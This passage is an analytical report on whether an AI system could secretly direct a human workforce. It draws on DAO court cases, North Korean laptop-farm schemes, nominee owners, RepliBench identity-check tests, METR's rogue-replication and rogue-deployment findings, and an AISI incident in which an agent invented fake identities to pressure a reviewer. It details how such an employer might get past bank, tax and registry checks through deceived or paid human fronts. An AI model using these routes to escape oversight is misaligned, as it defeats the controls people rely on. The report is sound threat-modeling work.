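Some DAOs never adopt a wrapper, and US courts have been unsympathetic to those that were sued. The best-known case involves bZeroX, a company that ran a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Its founders handed the platform to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued the DAO, alleging that it ran an illegal trading platform and broke AML rules.

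Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted by Blockworks suggested this was because anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a member and might have become liable for its debts. In June 2023 the judge ruled against the DAO by default and ordered it to pay $643,542 and take down its website, according to the CFTC (2023). The takedown order also covered the firms that provided its web hosting and domain name. In a separate order, the CFTC had already held the founders liable for the DAO's debts as members.

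Katten's *No Exemption for DAO from Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulations* explains that the court treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, and so as a "person" that can break the law. Nobody argued the other side, so the ruling is weaker authority than a contested one. But it shows where a court can apply pressure when no member will come forward. An AI-run employer also relies on hosting companies, which can switch it off more easily than anyone can change a blockchain.

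Two contested cases in California went further on members' liability. In one, users of the same bZx platform sued over their losses in 2022. In March 2023, before the Ooki DAO judgment, the court held that their complaint described a general partnership, whose co-owners are personally liable for its debts, but it made no final finding that anyone was liable. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) warns that every holder of a voting token could in theory be liable, even one with no real control.

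The other case concerned Lido DAO, which pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. A company called Dolphin CL asked the court to dismiss the claim. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the judge answered that Lido's alleged actions "are not those of an autonomous software program" but of "an entity run by people". He cited its votes, its treasury and the more than 70 employees it had allegedly hired. Two investment firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, failed to have the claims against them dismissed at that stage. JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* notes that the judge left the exact limits of the partnership for later. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that it is hard to say which token holders are partners.

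The judge's reasoning depends on there being people, because a partnership needs at least two persons who carry on a business together. An organization run entirely by software might have no partners, and its workers could then have nobody to sue for their wages unless a court held whoever launched the software responsible. If even a few humans took part, though, each could owe the whole wage bill. That is much worse than owning an LLC, and it should make people reluctant to help an AI-run employer that has no legal wrapper.

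### Does cryptocurrency remove the barrier or move it?

An employer with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay anyone in the world without anyone's approval. Some people conclude that this removes the bank barrier, while others argue that it only moves the barrier to the worker, who has to prove their identity before they can use the pay. That check does little to expose the employer, because the worker is a real person with real documents and will normally pass. If an exchange asks where the money came from, the worker can truthfully say it is wages.

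Paying wages in cryptocurrency makes recruitment harder. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, 8% of US adults had used cryptocurrency during the year, but only about 2% had used it to pay for something or send money. The survey doesn't report wages separately, but the share of people paid in cryptocurrency is presumably even smaller. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and gave $30 to everyone who downloaded the official wallet. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten found that most people who downloaded it stopped using it after spending the bonus. This might not be a problem for an AI system recruiting remote programmers who already hold stablecoins. An AI system hiring ten people to move boxes would have to turn away most applicants or persuade them to open an account at an exchange.

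Paying in cryptocurrency also leaves a record that anyone can read. If the warehouse pays ten wallets from one address every other Friday, an investigator who identifies one worker through an exchange can see the paying address and the other nine wallets. With bank transfers, the investigator would need the bank's records to learn this. The ledger doesn't include the employer's name, but it can show how large the workforce is and when it grows.

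A lawful employer would therefore gain little by giving up its bank, since it would still have to get dollars for payroll tax every payday. An employer that ignored payroll tax could last longer without an account. But the first worker it laid off might claim unemployment benefits, and the state would then find no wages on record and start asking who the employer was.

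## What do the North Korean remote worker schemes show?

US sanctions bar North Koreans from working for American companies and cut their country off from American banks. *Arizona woman in North Korean IT workers scheme sentenced to 8.5 years* (Gerut, 2025) reports that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies have nevertheless hired thousands of North Korean IT workers who applied under other people's names. The North Korean state directs this work and takes most of the pay, but its name does not appear in personnel files or bank records. This makes the schemes a useful comparison for a business that an AI system secretly directs, although in these cases it was the worker's identity that was false, not the employer's.

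### How the scheme works

A programmer, usually in China, Russia or North Korea, applies for a remote job using an American's identity. The American may have lent or sold it, or may not know it is being used. The hiring company ships a laptop to a US address, where a paid helper keeps it online so that the programmer can use it from abroad. Prosecutors call these helpers facilitators, and a home where a facilitator keeps such laptops is called a "laptop farm". The wages go into an account that a facilitator or another intermediary controls, and most of the money then leaves the US.

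Estimates of the total scale don't fit together well. Gerut cites UN figures of $250 million to $600 million a year. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries that tracks violations of UN sanctions on North Korea, put the workers' 2024 revenue at $350 million to $800 million, according to IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024*. But MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) counts only 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad in early 2025, plus 450 to 1,200 in North Korea. They typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives:

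1,450 × $3,500 × 12 = about $61 million a year

3,200 × $10,000 × 12 = $384 million a year

Most of the revenue estimate lies above this range. The best workers earn much more than $10,000 a month, and MSMT calls its head count conservative, which may explain part of the gap. The revenue estimate could also be too high. Either way, the workers probably number in the low thousands, similar to Cotra's lower guess for the workforce an AI system might need.

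### The main cases

Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms from her home in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how she labeled each laptop with the company that sent it and the identity associated with it.

Kejia Wang managed a larger group from New Jersey. He supervised at least five facilitators, including Zhenxing Wang, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* says that he traveled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean.

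Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, supplied schemes that other people ran. He sold and rented stolen identities to overseas workers through a website and paid people in three US states to host computers, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

Two smaller operators, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, each received 18 months in prison in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. In a Georgia case, three men lent out their names. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes the newest large case, an October 2026 indictment whose claims are still allegations.

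| Defendants | Period | US companies | Identities | Wages or revenue | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Oct. 2020–Oct. 2023 | 309 | 68 | Over $17 million | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | About 2021–Oct. 2024 | Over 100 | At least 80 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 2021–May 2024 | 40 | Up to 871 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |
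| Erick Prince | June 2020–Aug. 2024 | Over 64 | Not stated | Over $943,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022–Aug. 2023 | At least 4 | 1 | Over $250,000 | 18 months |
| Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay | Sept. 2019–Nov. 2022 | Not stated | Their own | About $1.28 million | 12 months for Travis |
| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena Carrillo and others | 2019–2025 | Over 70 | Over 25 | About $3 million | Awaiting trial |

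The amounts in this table add up to about $28 million over roughly six years. The lowest UN estimate for a single year is almost nine times that, so these cases cover only a small part of the activity.

### Which checks failed?

The workers in the Georgia case passed their employers' video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. The three men helped them pass, and Travis and Salazar took drug tests in person, according to an earlier Justice Department announcement. A fingerprint check on Travis, who was a serving soldier at the time, could correctly identify him without revealing that somebody else would do the job. Banks have the same problem when they verify the identity of the person a company names as its controller.

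Intermediaries weakened the hiring checks further. Chapman's workers often got their jobs through temporary staffing companies, according to Security Affairs' *Arizona woman sentenced for aiding North Korea in U.S. IT job fraud*. Prince used his own staffing company, Taggcar, to supply "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false identities. Clients that trusted Taggcar's certification left the hiring checks to the man deceiving them.

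The right-to-work check also failed repeatedly. Participants in the Chapman scheme sent false documents to the Department of Homeland Security at least 100 times. A stolen identity is well suited to passing this check because its real owner usually has the right to work.

Payroll reporting made the false records look more genuine. Employers reported the wages to the IRS and the Social Security Administration under the names of real Americans, so the agencies had no obvious reason to doubt that those people had earned them. The victims noticed first. Gerut reports that some faced tax liabilities for wages they had never received, and that one was refused unemployment benefits because an IT worker was using their Social Security number.

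The banking evidence is the most relevant to an AI-run employer. The Wangs set up three shell companies, Hopana Tech LLC, Tony WKJ LLC and Independent Lab LLC, and opened financial accounts for them. The companies had no employees or operations, but they made the overseas workers appear to be affiliated with American businesses. The accounts received millions of dollars from the deceived employers, much of which then went abroad.

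The Justice Department doesn't describe what the banks asked when the Wangs opened these accounts. The two men were real and had created the companies, so a bank could have correctly verified them as the people in control. The lie was about what the companies did, and a bank would have had to detect it from the transactions. Prosecutors allege in the 2026 indictment that an uncharged facilitator moved more than $320,000 through accounts opened under false names, which would mean that some identity checks failed.

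Financial firms caught some accounts. Amnokgang, a North Korean company with IT workers in Russia, had many payments blocked and accounts suspended at the payments firm Payoneer. A collaborator in Vietnam then opened a checking account for it at a US institution, with an Argentine named as the beneficiary, according to MSMT. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) lists frequent changes of bank account and address as a warning sign and attributes them partly to bans. Closing an account therefore delays the scheme and may cost it some money, but the workers can usually get another.

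### How the schemes came to light

Court announcements give much more detail about how the schemes ended than about how investigators first heard of them. Chapman's ended in October 2023, when agents searched her home and seized more than 90 laptops. Knoot had run his laptop farm for about 13 months when the FBI searched his home. He then lied to investigators and destroyed evidence. In the Wang case, agents searched eight locations in October 2024 and recovered over 70 laptops and remote access devices. The Justice Department seized Didenko's website in May 2024 and redirected its visitors to the FBI.

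None of these announcements says that a company registry or a bank's account-opening check first raised suspicion, though IRS criminal investigators did work on the Chapman case. The FBI told the Justice Department (2026) that close coordination with private companies was central to its latest operation, and the security firm CrowdStrike says it assisted. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security firm, Nisos, infiltrated a group of North Korean workers. Analysts at 38 North learned about a group of animators because somebody in North Korea had misconfigured a server.

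The schemes in the table lasted between one year and about six, but the individual jobs were probably much shorter. Chapman's scheme brought in about $55,000 per company on average, and the Wangs' about $50,000. That is well under a year's pay for most American programmers, so a typical job may have lasted a few months. Some jobs were presumably short contracts, and others may have ended because the employer became suspicious or disliked the work. The schemes survived because losing one job didn't affect the others.

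Laptop farms have also become smaller. By June 2025, agents had searched 29 suspected farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers, according to HSToday's *DOJ Cracks Down on North Korean Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Companies*. That is about seven per farm. In September 2026, they searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices, or fewer than five per home, according to figures in Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026). The FBI says the workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that one raid does less damage. CrowdStrike, quoted by Otto, expects such raids to have only a limited effect.

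The FBI advises employers to combine many weak signals throughout a person's employment, because no single signal reliably identifies North Korean remote workers. It also warns that aggressive filters would harm genuine remote workers. Investigators looking for AI-run employers would face a similar problem, since most companies with an inattentive owner are harmless.

### Does the comparison fit an AI-run employer?

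An AI-run employer would face much weaker identity checks from its workers than the North Koreans faced from their employers. A company hiring a remote programmer can demand a passport, a video call and a drug test, and can lose valuable data if it hires an impostor, while a person applying for a warehouse job rarely asks for proof of the owner's identity. The difficult checks would come from the AI-run employer's bank and the tax authorities. The North Korean cases show less about those, because the deceived companies already had bank accounts and payroll systems.

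In one newer practice, the employer hides its identity rather than the worker, which is closer to what an AI-run employer would do. The FBI reports that North Korean workers increasingly get a Western job and then hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, to do it for a fraction of the salary. They also post fake job openings to recruit American helpers, and invent companies to make the offers believable. The FBI doesn't say how many freelancers are involved or what they know, but the practice shows that a hidden employer can recruit for remote work without being an established American company. It is weaker evidence about a warehouse, where ten people work in the same building every day and can talk to each other about a boss none of them has met.

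#### The human helpers

At Chapman's sentencing, an FBI official said that even the North Korean government "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". The court cases support this claim, although officials also have a reason to make it, because they want to deter other helpers. Every scheme in the table relied on people in the United States to receive laptops, and some also needed them to take tests or collect wages.

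AI has not removed this need so far. The group that Nisos infiltrated used AI in job interviews but still relied on an American laptop farm. In July 2026, the United States and allied governments warned that North Korean workers were using more AI, and also more human stand-ins for interviews and even in-person meetings, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). As employers got better at spotting false applicants, the workers hired more helpers. Stricter checks on an AI-run employer might likewise lead it to rely on more human helpers, which would increase the number of people who could expose it.

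The helpers received a small share of what the schemes earned. Chapman's fees came to about 1% of her scheme's revenue. Knoot received $15,100, or about 6% of the wages earned through his laptops, and Prince received about 9%. The Wangs and four other facilitators shared nearly $700,000, at most 14% of their scheme's revenue. Phagnasay earned $3,450 for lending his name, though the court ordered him to forfeit $681,926. An AI system with enough money to pay ten workers could easily afford fees like these.

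The helpers were also the people police could reach. Eight other defendants in the Wang case were still at large when the two men were sentenced, and the two North Koreans charged alongside Prince are fugitives. An AI-run employer would have a similar advantage because police can't arrest software, but it would lose more if its helper went to prison. The North Koreans could move to another job and laptop farm, while an employer with one company, one lease and one payroll account might have to close if it lost the person whose name was on all three.

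#### What the state supplied

North Korea gives its workers support that an AI system acting alone would have to find for itself. Government ministries send out teams of trained programmers. In Laos, experienced workers taught new arrivals technical skills and English before leaving. According to a US Treasury statement described in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026), a team leader in Russia monitored workers and made sure they met earnings targets. The Treasury also accuses two Russians of laundering or converting about $3.5 million each for Amnokgang.

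The workers also have places to live where American police can't arrest them. MSMT says one of its members told China about four groups of workers in 2024, and that China has not indicated that it acted. The FBI knows of no other country that devotes national resources to employment fraud like this. Criminals without a government behind them may find this kind of fraud too hard or not profitable enough.

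An AI system might need less of this support. It wouldn't have to train people to write job applications or house programmers, and it could work for many companies at once. But it would have to pay for computing power and find a way to turn its earnings into wages. It would also have no friendly government to protect its intermediaries. As with the pandemic loan frauds, the schemes' success at taking money from others is weak evidence that an AI system could keep paying staff.

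North Korean workers steal identities and data, and some have threatened former employers after losing their jobs, so their victims have strong reasons to contact the police. But an AI-run warehouse that used a willing owner and paid its staff on time might give nobody a reason to complain.

#### Schemes that nobody found

Everything known about these schemes comes from the ones that investigators or researchers discovered. The Record noted in its report on Chapman that neither security companies nor law enforcement has said how many laptop farms they think exist. Undiscovered schemes may have had more careful helpers, or kept each operation small. If so, anyone judging from the known cases will overestimate how likely a helper is to be caught.

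The court cases also leave out applicants who were rejected early, because the companies that rejected them have little to report and prosecutors have little to charge. The cases therefore make hiring checks look worse than they are. Chapman's workers tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and generally failed. But a federal agency did hire a North Korean worker, according to *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026).

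The durations have the same weakness, because they measure how long a scheme ran before investigators stopped it, and schemes that are still running aren't in the table. Investigators have also had several years to learn to recognize laptop farms. They have no such experience with businesses secretly directed by AI, so the first such businesses could last longer than these cases suggest.

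## What if the human owner is real but passive, paid or deceived?

A real person who agrees to be named as a company's owner is the hardest case for identity checks, because they can show their own passport and there is no false identity to detect. The North Korean workers had to pass as someone else, so each check gave an employer a chance to notice.

At an AI-run employer, four kinds of people might be in this position:

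- A professional nominee director sits on the board for a fee and follows a client's instructions.
- A paid front owner claims to own and run a business they have nothing to do with.
- A deceived owner believes a false story about what the business does or who is behind it.
- An investor sets up a lawful business, lets an AI system run it and eventually stops reading its reports.

Only the front owner has to lie. The other kinds of owner may be able to answer every question honestly, so the law differs for each kind.

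### Nominee directors and their disclosure

FATF expects countries to prevent the misuse of nominees by taking at least one of three measures, according to CFATF's *Revisions to Recommendation 24, Part 4* (2024), a summary by FATF's Caribbean partner body: making nominees disclose their role and the person they act for, licensing them, or banning them. If a country requires disclosure, its public register should mark nominees, for example with an asterisk. A ban alone is not enough, because a friend or relative can still follow instructions informally.

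Singapore combines disclosure with a form of licensing. It requires every company to have a director who lives there, so foreign owners often hire one. Since June 2025, companies have had to tell the registry which directors and shareholders are nominees and whom they act for. The public can see who is a nominee, but only the authorities can see whom they act for. Anyone who works commercially as a nominee director must get the position through a registered service provider, which must judge whether they are suitable.

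These rules are written for cases where a person or company gives the instructions. When FATF revised its standard in March 2022, it added definitions of nominator and nominee. A nominator, who instructs the nominee, is "an individual, group of individuals or legal person". An AI system is none of these, so on a literal reading, a director who took orders only from an AI system would have no nominator to disclose.

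The rules work better if the AI system acts through a company. That company would be the nominator, and a licensed nominee must also record the human for whom they ultimately act. An AI-run employer has no such human, so an honest nominee would have to leave the record blank or turn the client away. An inspector who found it blank would have good reason to investigate. This check is more useful than checking the nominee's passport again, but it depends on the nominee being honest and the country having inspectors.

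British law also requires nominee directors to exercise independent judgment, so one who simply obeys instructions breaches that duty, whether the instructions come from a person or from software. But directors owe this duty to the company, and a company controlled by an AI system is unlikely to sue its director for following that system's instructions.

### How often do nominees appear in laundering cases?

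The best-known official review of such cases, FATF and the Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), analyzed 106 case studies of schemes that hid who owned or controlled assets. The Egmont Group is a network of the national agencies that receive suspicious activity reports from banks.

Nominees appeared in a large majority of the cases. The review identified informal nominees, such as spouses, children and business associates, as the greatest concern. Most cases also involved a professional, such as a lawyer, an accountant or a company service provider. About half of these professionals appeared to be complicit, and the others were unwitting or negligent. Complicit company service providers were more likely to have been willfully blind than fully involved.

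Only four professionals reported a suspicion to the authorities. A majority of the 106 cases, or at least 54, involved at least one professional, so at most about 7% of the professionals reported anything.

These figures don't show how common nominees are in money laundering generally, because the review chose schemes that concealed ownership, and using a nominee is an obvious way to do that. They also don't show what share of nominees launder money, because nobody counted the nominees who do ordinary work for lawful clients. A professional who turned away a suspicious customer would probably not appear in the review.

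The review found that most of the real owners combined nominees or other intermediaries with some direct hold over the assets, and only a few relied on indirect control alone. This finding may matter more for AI-run employers, because an AI system cannot legally own shares and would always depend on someone else's ownership. It could hold the passwords to the company's bank account, but the bank would cancel them if the named owner asked.

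### Paid front owners

CFATF describes "signature for sale" agreements, in which the nominee is a front with no real connection to the company. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a World Bank report by two of the *Global Shell Games* researchers, analyzes how people who control shell companies use nominees to hide.

A front owner's clearest offense is making false statements. In the United States, the person who signs an EIN application declares under penalty of perjury that it is true. Someone who signs as the responsible party while knowing that they control nothing therefore takes a serious risk, even if the business is harmless. In Britain, it is an offense to give the company registry false information without a reasonable excuse, and a more serious one to do so knowingly. CFATF recommends relying more on penalties for false statements to deal with informal nominees,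 because disclosure and licensing rules are hard to apply to people who are not known to be nominees.

Front owners may also be liable for crimes that the business commits. To convict them of money laundering, US prosecutors generally must prove that they knew the money came from a crime, while British prosecutors need only prove that they suspected it. Neither country's money laundering law would apply to an AI-run warehouse that earned its money honestly, whatever the front owner suspected about who was in charge.

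An AI system would have less protection against a dishonest front owner than a human principal has. If the front owner of the ten-person warehouse sold the business and kept the money, a human principal could sue for it, though that might mean admitting to the arrangement. An AI system could not sue in its own name. It could have another company bring the claim, but then someone would have to explain to a court who controlled that company.

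### The investor who stops reading the reports

An investor who lets an AI system run a lawful business has usually done nothing wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who gives market research, product design and an investor pitch to AI agents without overseeing them. The agents might break a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead investors. Kolt notes that it would be difficult to hold the founder liable for these acts. Any debt would normally stay with the company.

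Company directors have a duty to pay attention, and courts have sometimes enforced it severely. The classic American case is *Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, which New Jersey's highest court decided in 1981. Lillian Pritchard was a director and the largest shareholder of an insurance brokerage that her sons ran. She had visited its offices once and never read its financial statements. Her sons took millions of dollars of clients' money and recorded it in those statements as loans to shareholders. The court held that she should have read the statements and objected, and made her estate liable for more than $10 million.

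Pritchard had not joined in the theft or known about it, so the case shows that ignorance is not always a defense. But the case reached court because the brokerage had gone bankrupt and its clients had lost money it held for them. If the warehouse is solvent and the investor is its only owner, nobody has much reason to complain if the investor neglects it. Delaware also lets an LLC's operating agreement remove the managers' duties of care and loyalty.

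The workers could not easily enforce these duties either. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a decision to adopt AI falls under directors' duty to act in the company's best interests. But it acknowledges that courts rarely enforce this duty and that employees have very little ability to invoke it.

Fagan expects directors to need to do less over time. If tax software becomes more accurate than human specialists, directors could meet their duty by making sure it stays more accurate, perhaps just by checking that it is up to date. Accountants, similarly, aren't expected to redo a calculator's sums by hand. This argument is convincing for tax returns, which have right answers, but less so for a whole business, because an owner can't use accuracy tests to decide whether to hire another 90 people for the warehouse.

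#### Willful blindness

Criminal law treats deliberate ignorance much like knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out the usual test in 2011, in *Global-Tech v. SEB*. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

An investor who stops reading reports because the business is doing well is careless at most. An investor is probably willfully blind if they stop reading after a supplier warns that the company is sending false invoices, and they tell the AI system not to forward such warnings. But willful blindness requires avoiding knowledge of a crime, and it generally isn't a crime to let software make a lawful company's decisions.

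### When does the owner stop being in control?

The founder in the earlier example gradually leaves the running of the warehouse to an AI system. Different records would show each stage, but none of them would normally reach a government agency.

| What changes | Record that could show it | Who would have the record |
|---|---|---|
| The founder stops choosing staff | Messages approving or rejecting applicants | The company |
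| The founder stops approving payments | A log that separates the software's actions from the owner's | The bank or its technology partner, if either keeps such a log |
| The founder stops reading reports | A record of which reports the founder opened | The company or its software supplier |
| The founder can no longer run the business without the AI system | A failed attempt to do so | Usually nobody, because nobody has tried |
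| The founder can no longer stop the AI system | A refused instruction to the bank or hosting company | Whoever refused it |

The first three changes show that the founder has stopped using their control, but not that they have lost it. An owner who is satisfied with a good human manager might leave the same records. A message in which the founder overruled the AI system last month would be strong evidence of control, but a year without such a message is only weak evidence against it.

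The last two changes can happen years apart. After 18 months away, a founder may know too little about the suppliers, staff and payroll to direct the business, but can probably still close its bank account with a phone call. An owner whom the bank recognizes may never lose control, if control means the power to stop or replace the system.

Property law doesn't provide an earlier cutoff. Fagan would treat a lost AI system like a wild animal that escapes its captor and stays free for too long. The next person to capture the system could keep it, but only if nobody could trace it to an owner. The warehouse belongs to a company with a known owner, who would still own the company after ignoring it for ten years.

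#### Orphan, Inc.

Fagan's main example, Orphan, Inc., also separates ownership from control. A company called Parent, Inc. builds an AI tool that looks for unpatented inventions linking existing patents, and tells it to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the tool sets up Orphan, Inc., which uses some of these inventions to sell medical diagnostic software and keeps the profits. Unlike the warehouse founder, who starts with control and gradually stops using it, Parent never had control of Orphan, Inc. because it didn't know the company existed.

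Fagan thinks current law would probably not allow Orphan, Inc., because no person or human-run company would be in charge of it. Bayern and LoPucki read LLC law more permissively. If the law changed to allow it, Fagan argues, Parent should own Orphan, Inc. under the doctrine of accession, which gives the owner of a cow its calf. The argument is mainly economic, because Parent would invest less in useful tools if it could lose what they produced. Courts could also hold Parent liable for what the tool did without proof of fault, which is called strict liability.

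This would give Orphan, Inc. an owner that could be sued, but nobody would have controlled it in the meantime. The company would not appear in Parent's accounts. Parent could find out about it from the tool's activity logs, if the tool kept any and someone at Parent read them. Parent could then take over if it had access to the code. If it left Orphan, Inc. alone and collected the profits, it would be in much the same position as the investor with the warehouse.

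### What is a named person good for?

A named owner can be useful even if they decide nothing. Police can question them, they can withdraw their consent, and a court can punish them if they broke the law. This is the reasoning behind proposals to require an accountable human in every company.

These advantages vary with the type of owner. A front owner has the most to reveal and to fear, so the threat of punishment might persuade them to cooperate, as it might with the Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers. A professional nominee has a reputation or license to protect and should have a client file. The investor has probably committed no crime, so punishment is a weak threat, but they can explain which AI system runs the business and can shut it down.

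The deceived owner is the hardest case. A woman might believe that she owns a small warehouse business backed by a foreign investor she knows through emails and phone calls, but there is no investor, and an AI system writes the messages. She would have no crime to confess, and fear of prison wouldn't have stopped her from taking part, because she thought everything was lawful.

If questioned, she would probably hand over the messages, phone numbers and payment records, since she has no reason to protect the investor. Investigators could trace these to an account or a server. But her sincere account of an investor could also suggest more strongly than an empty file would that a human runs the business, and investigators might lose months looking for a human fraudster who matched her description.

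The owner's power to withdraw consent is more useful than her testimony. Once she believes the police, she can tell the bank to freeze the account that day, and the AI system has no legal standing to object. The ten workers would then need someone to pay their last wages. But she can act only after someone else becomes suspicious and tells her, and her bank has little reason for suspicion because her passport and address are genuine and she answers its questions honestly.

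## How much would the checks slow an AI seeking a hidden workforce?

An AI system would get past most identity checks if it had a human owner who could show a genuine passport. Otherwise it would have to use a false identity, and researchers have tested whether AI models could do that.

### Tests of AI systems

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published RepliBench. It tests 20 kinds of task that an AI system might have to complete to copy itself across the internet without human help, such as renting computers and obtaining money. In one task, the model had to pass a simple simulated KYC check as an invented person.

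All seven models tested in AISI's *RepliBench* failed the identity check. AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system without human helpers. The same models were good at renting computers and making cryptocurrency payments. For 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, though this fell to nine on the hardest versions. Ten attempts is generous for an identity check, since a bank that had caught several forgeries from one applicant would probably not look at more documents from them.

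AISI expected results on the identity check to improve substantially, because image generators had become better since its tests. Its later figures don't show whether that happened, because they include no separate score for the identity check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 kinds of task. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI warned that all the tasks were simplified versions of real ones. As of late October 2026, AISI's *Blog* listed no newer RepliBench results.

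Models have improved a lot since then, so the best ones may no longer fail. But a real bank can also compare an applicant's details with other records, which makes its check harder to pass than a simple simulated one.

The closest evidence from 2026 comes from an accident during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise in July, in which AI agents had internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It created several fake online identities to pressure the person reviewing changes, who refused to accept the code.

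Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and could not tell how far the agent believed that the people were real. The incident is still decent evidence that an AI system might invent people when a task is hard. It provides almost no evidence that a bank would accept them, because opening a bank account requires far more proof of identity than opening an account on a software website.

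### What METR concluded about rogue AI

In 2024 METR described a scenario it called "rogue replication", in which an AI system that had escaped human control might earn money online, for example through scams, and spend it on computing power to run more copies of itself. Those copies could then do the same. METR argued that the population might grow very large even though none of the copies had legal standing.

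METR later assessed whether existing AI systems could do this. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR defined rogue replication as the ability to acquire and keep the resources needed to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. It judged this very unlikely for OpenAI's models over the following six months, unless progress sped up sharply.

Part of the reasoning was about the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time. METR estimated this at about 2 hours 40 minutes and expected OpenAI's models to stay below 20 hours until April 2026, even on aggressive assumptions. It also thought agents trying to avoid fraud teams and police would need to be much more reliable than they were. Earlier agents had solved hard programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking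 a vending machine.

That forecast is now out of date. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the 20-hour limit no longer offers much reassurance. The argument about fraud teams and police holds up better because it doesn't depend on how long a programming task an agent can finish.

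METR has since studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that those agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, and that they were notably weaker at stealth and at predicting an opponent's actions. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

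The companies approved what non-public information METR could publish, and any of them could have withdrawn without anyone being told. A more important limitation here is that METR studied agents on an AI company's own computers, where the company can read the agents' reasoning and switch the machines off. Banks and tax agencies have no such access to a customer's AI system, so an agent that could not hide from its developer might still hide from them.

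### Why hiring people is different from renting computers

METR's 2024 argument was mainly about computing power. An AI system could go from ten rented computers to a thousand by repeating one online purchase, the kind of task AISI found models already did well in 2025. If a provider closed its account, the system could move its software to another provider the same day.

Workers are much harder to add and replace than rented computers. Each worker has to find the job, accept it and turn up. Each also adds at least two tax and employment filings a year. If a warehouse loses its bank account or its lease, its staff can't be copied to another building. Workers can also become suspicious of their employer.

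An AI-run employer has an advantage over a rogue AI that lives on scams, because it can work openly and leaves no victims to go to the police. Its warehouse, for example, can have a sign, a website and satisfied customers, and only the identity of the decision-maker is secret.

Growth would probably be slower, but each step would attract less suspicion, so METR's scenario is a weak guide to how long a hidden workforce could last.

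### A simple model of exposure

Suppose an AI system runs *k* separate firms, and each has the same chance *h* of exposure in any year. Exposure here means that somebody discovers that an AI system directs the firm and tells the authorities. One firm gets through a year undiscovered with a chance of 1 − *h*. If the firms' risks are independent, the chance that nobody exposes any of them in *t* years is:

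(1 − *h*)^(*kt*)

With *h* = 2% and *k* = 100, the chance that no firm is exposed is 0.98^100, or about 13%, after one year and 0.98^300, or about 0.2%, after three. The chance of at least one exposure passes 50% after about four months, compared with 34 years for a single firm with the same yearly risk.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of *h*. The known North Korean schemes lasted between one and about six years, which suggests a yearly risk well above 2%, but they are a poor guide to a lawful business. The result is very sensitive to *h*. If *h* were 0.1%, a hundred firms would have a 90% chance of all getting through one year and a 74% chance of all getting through three.

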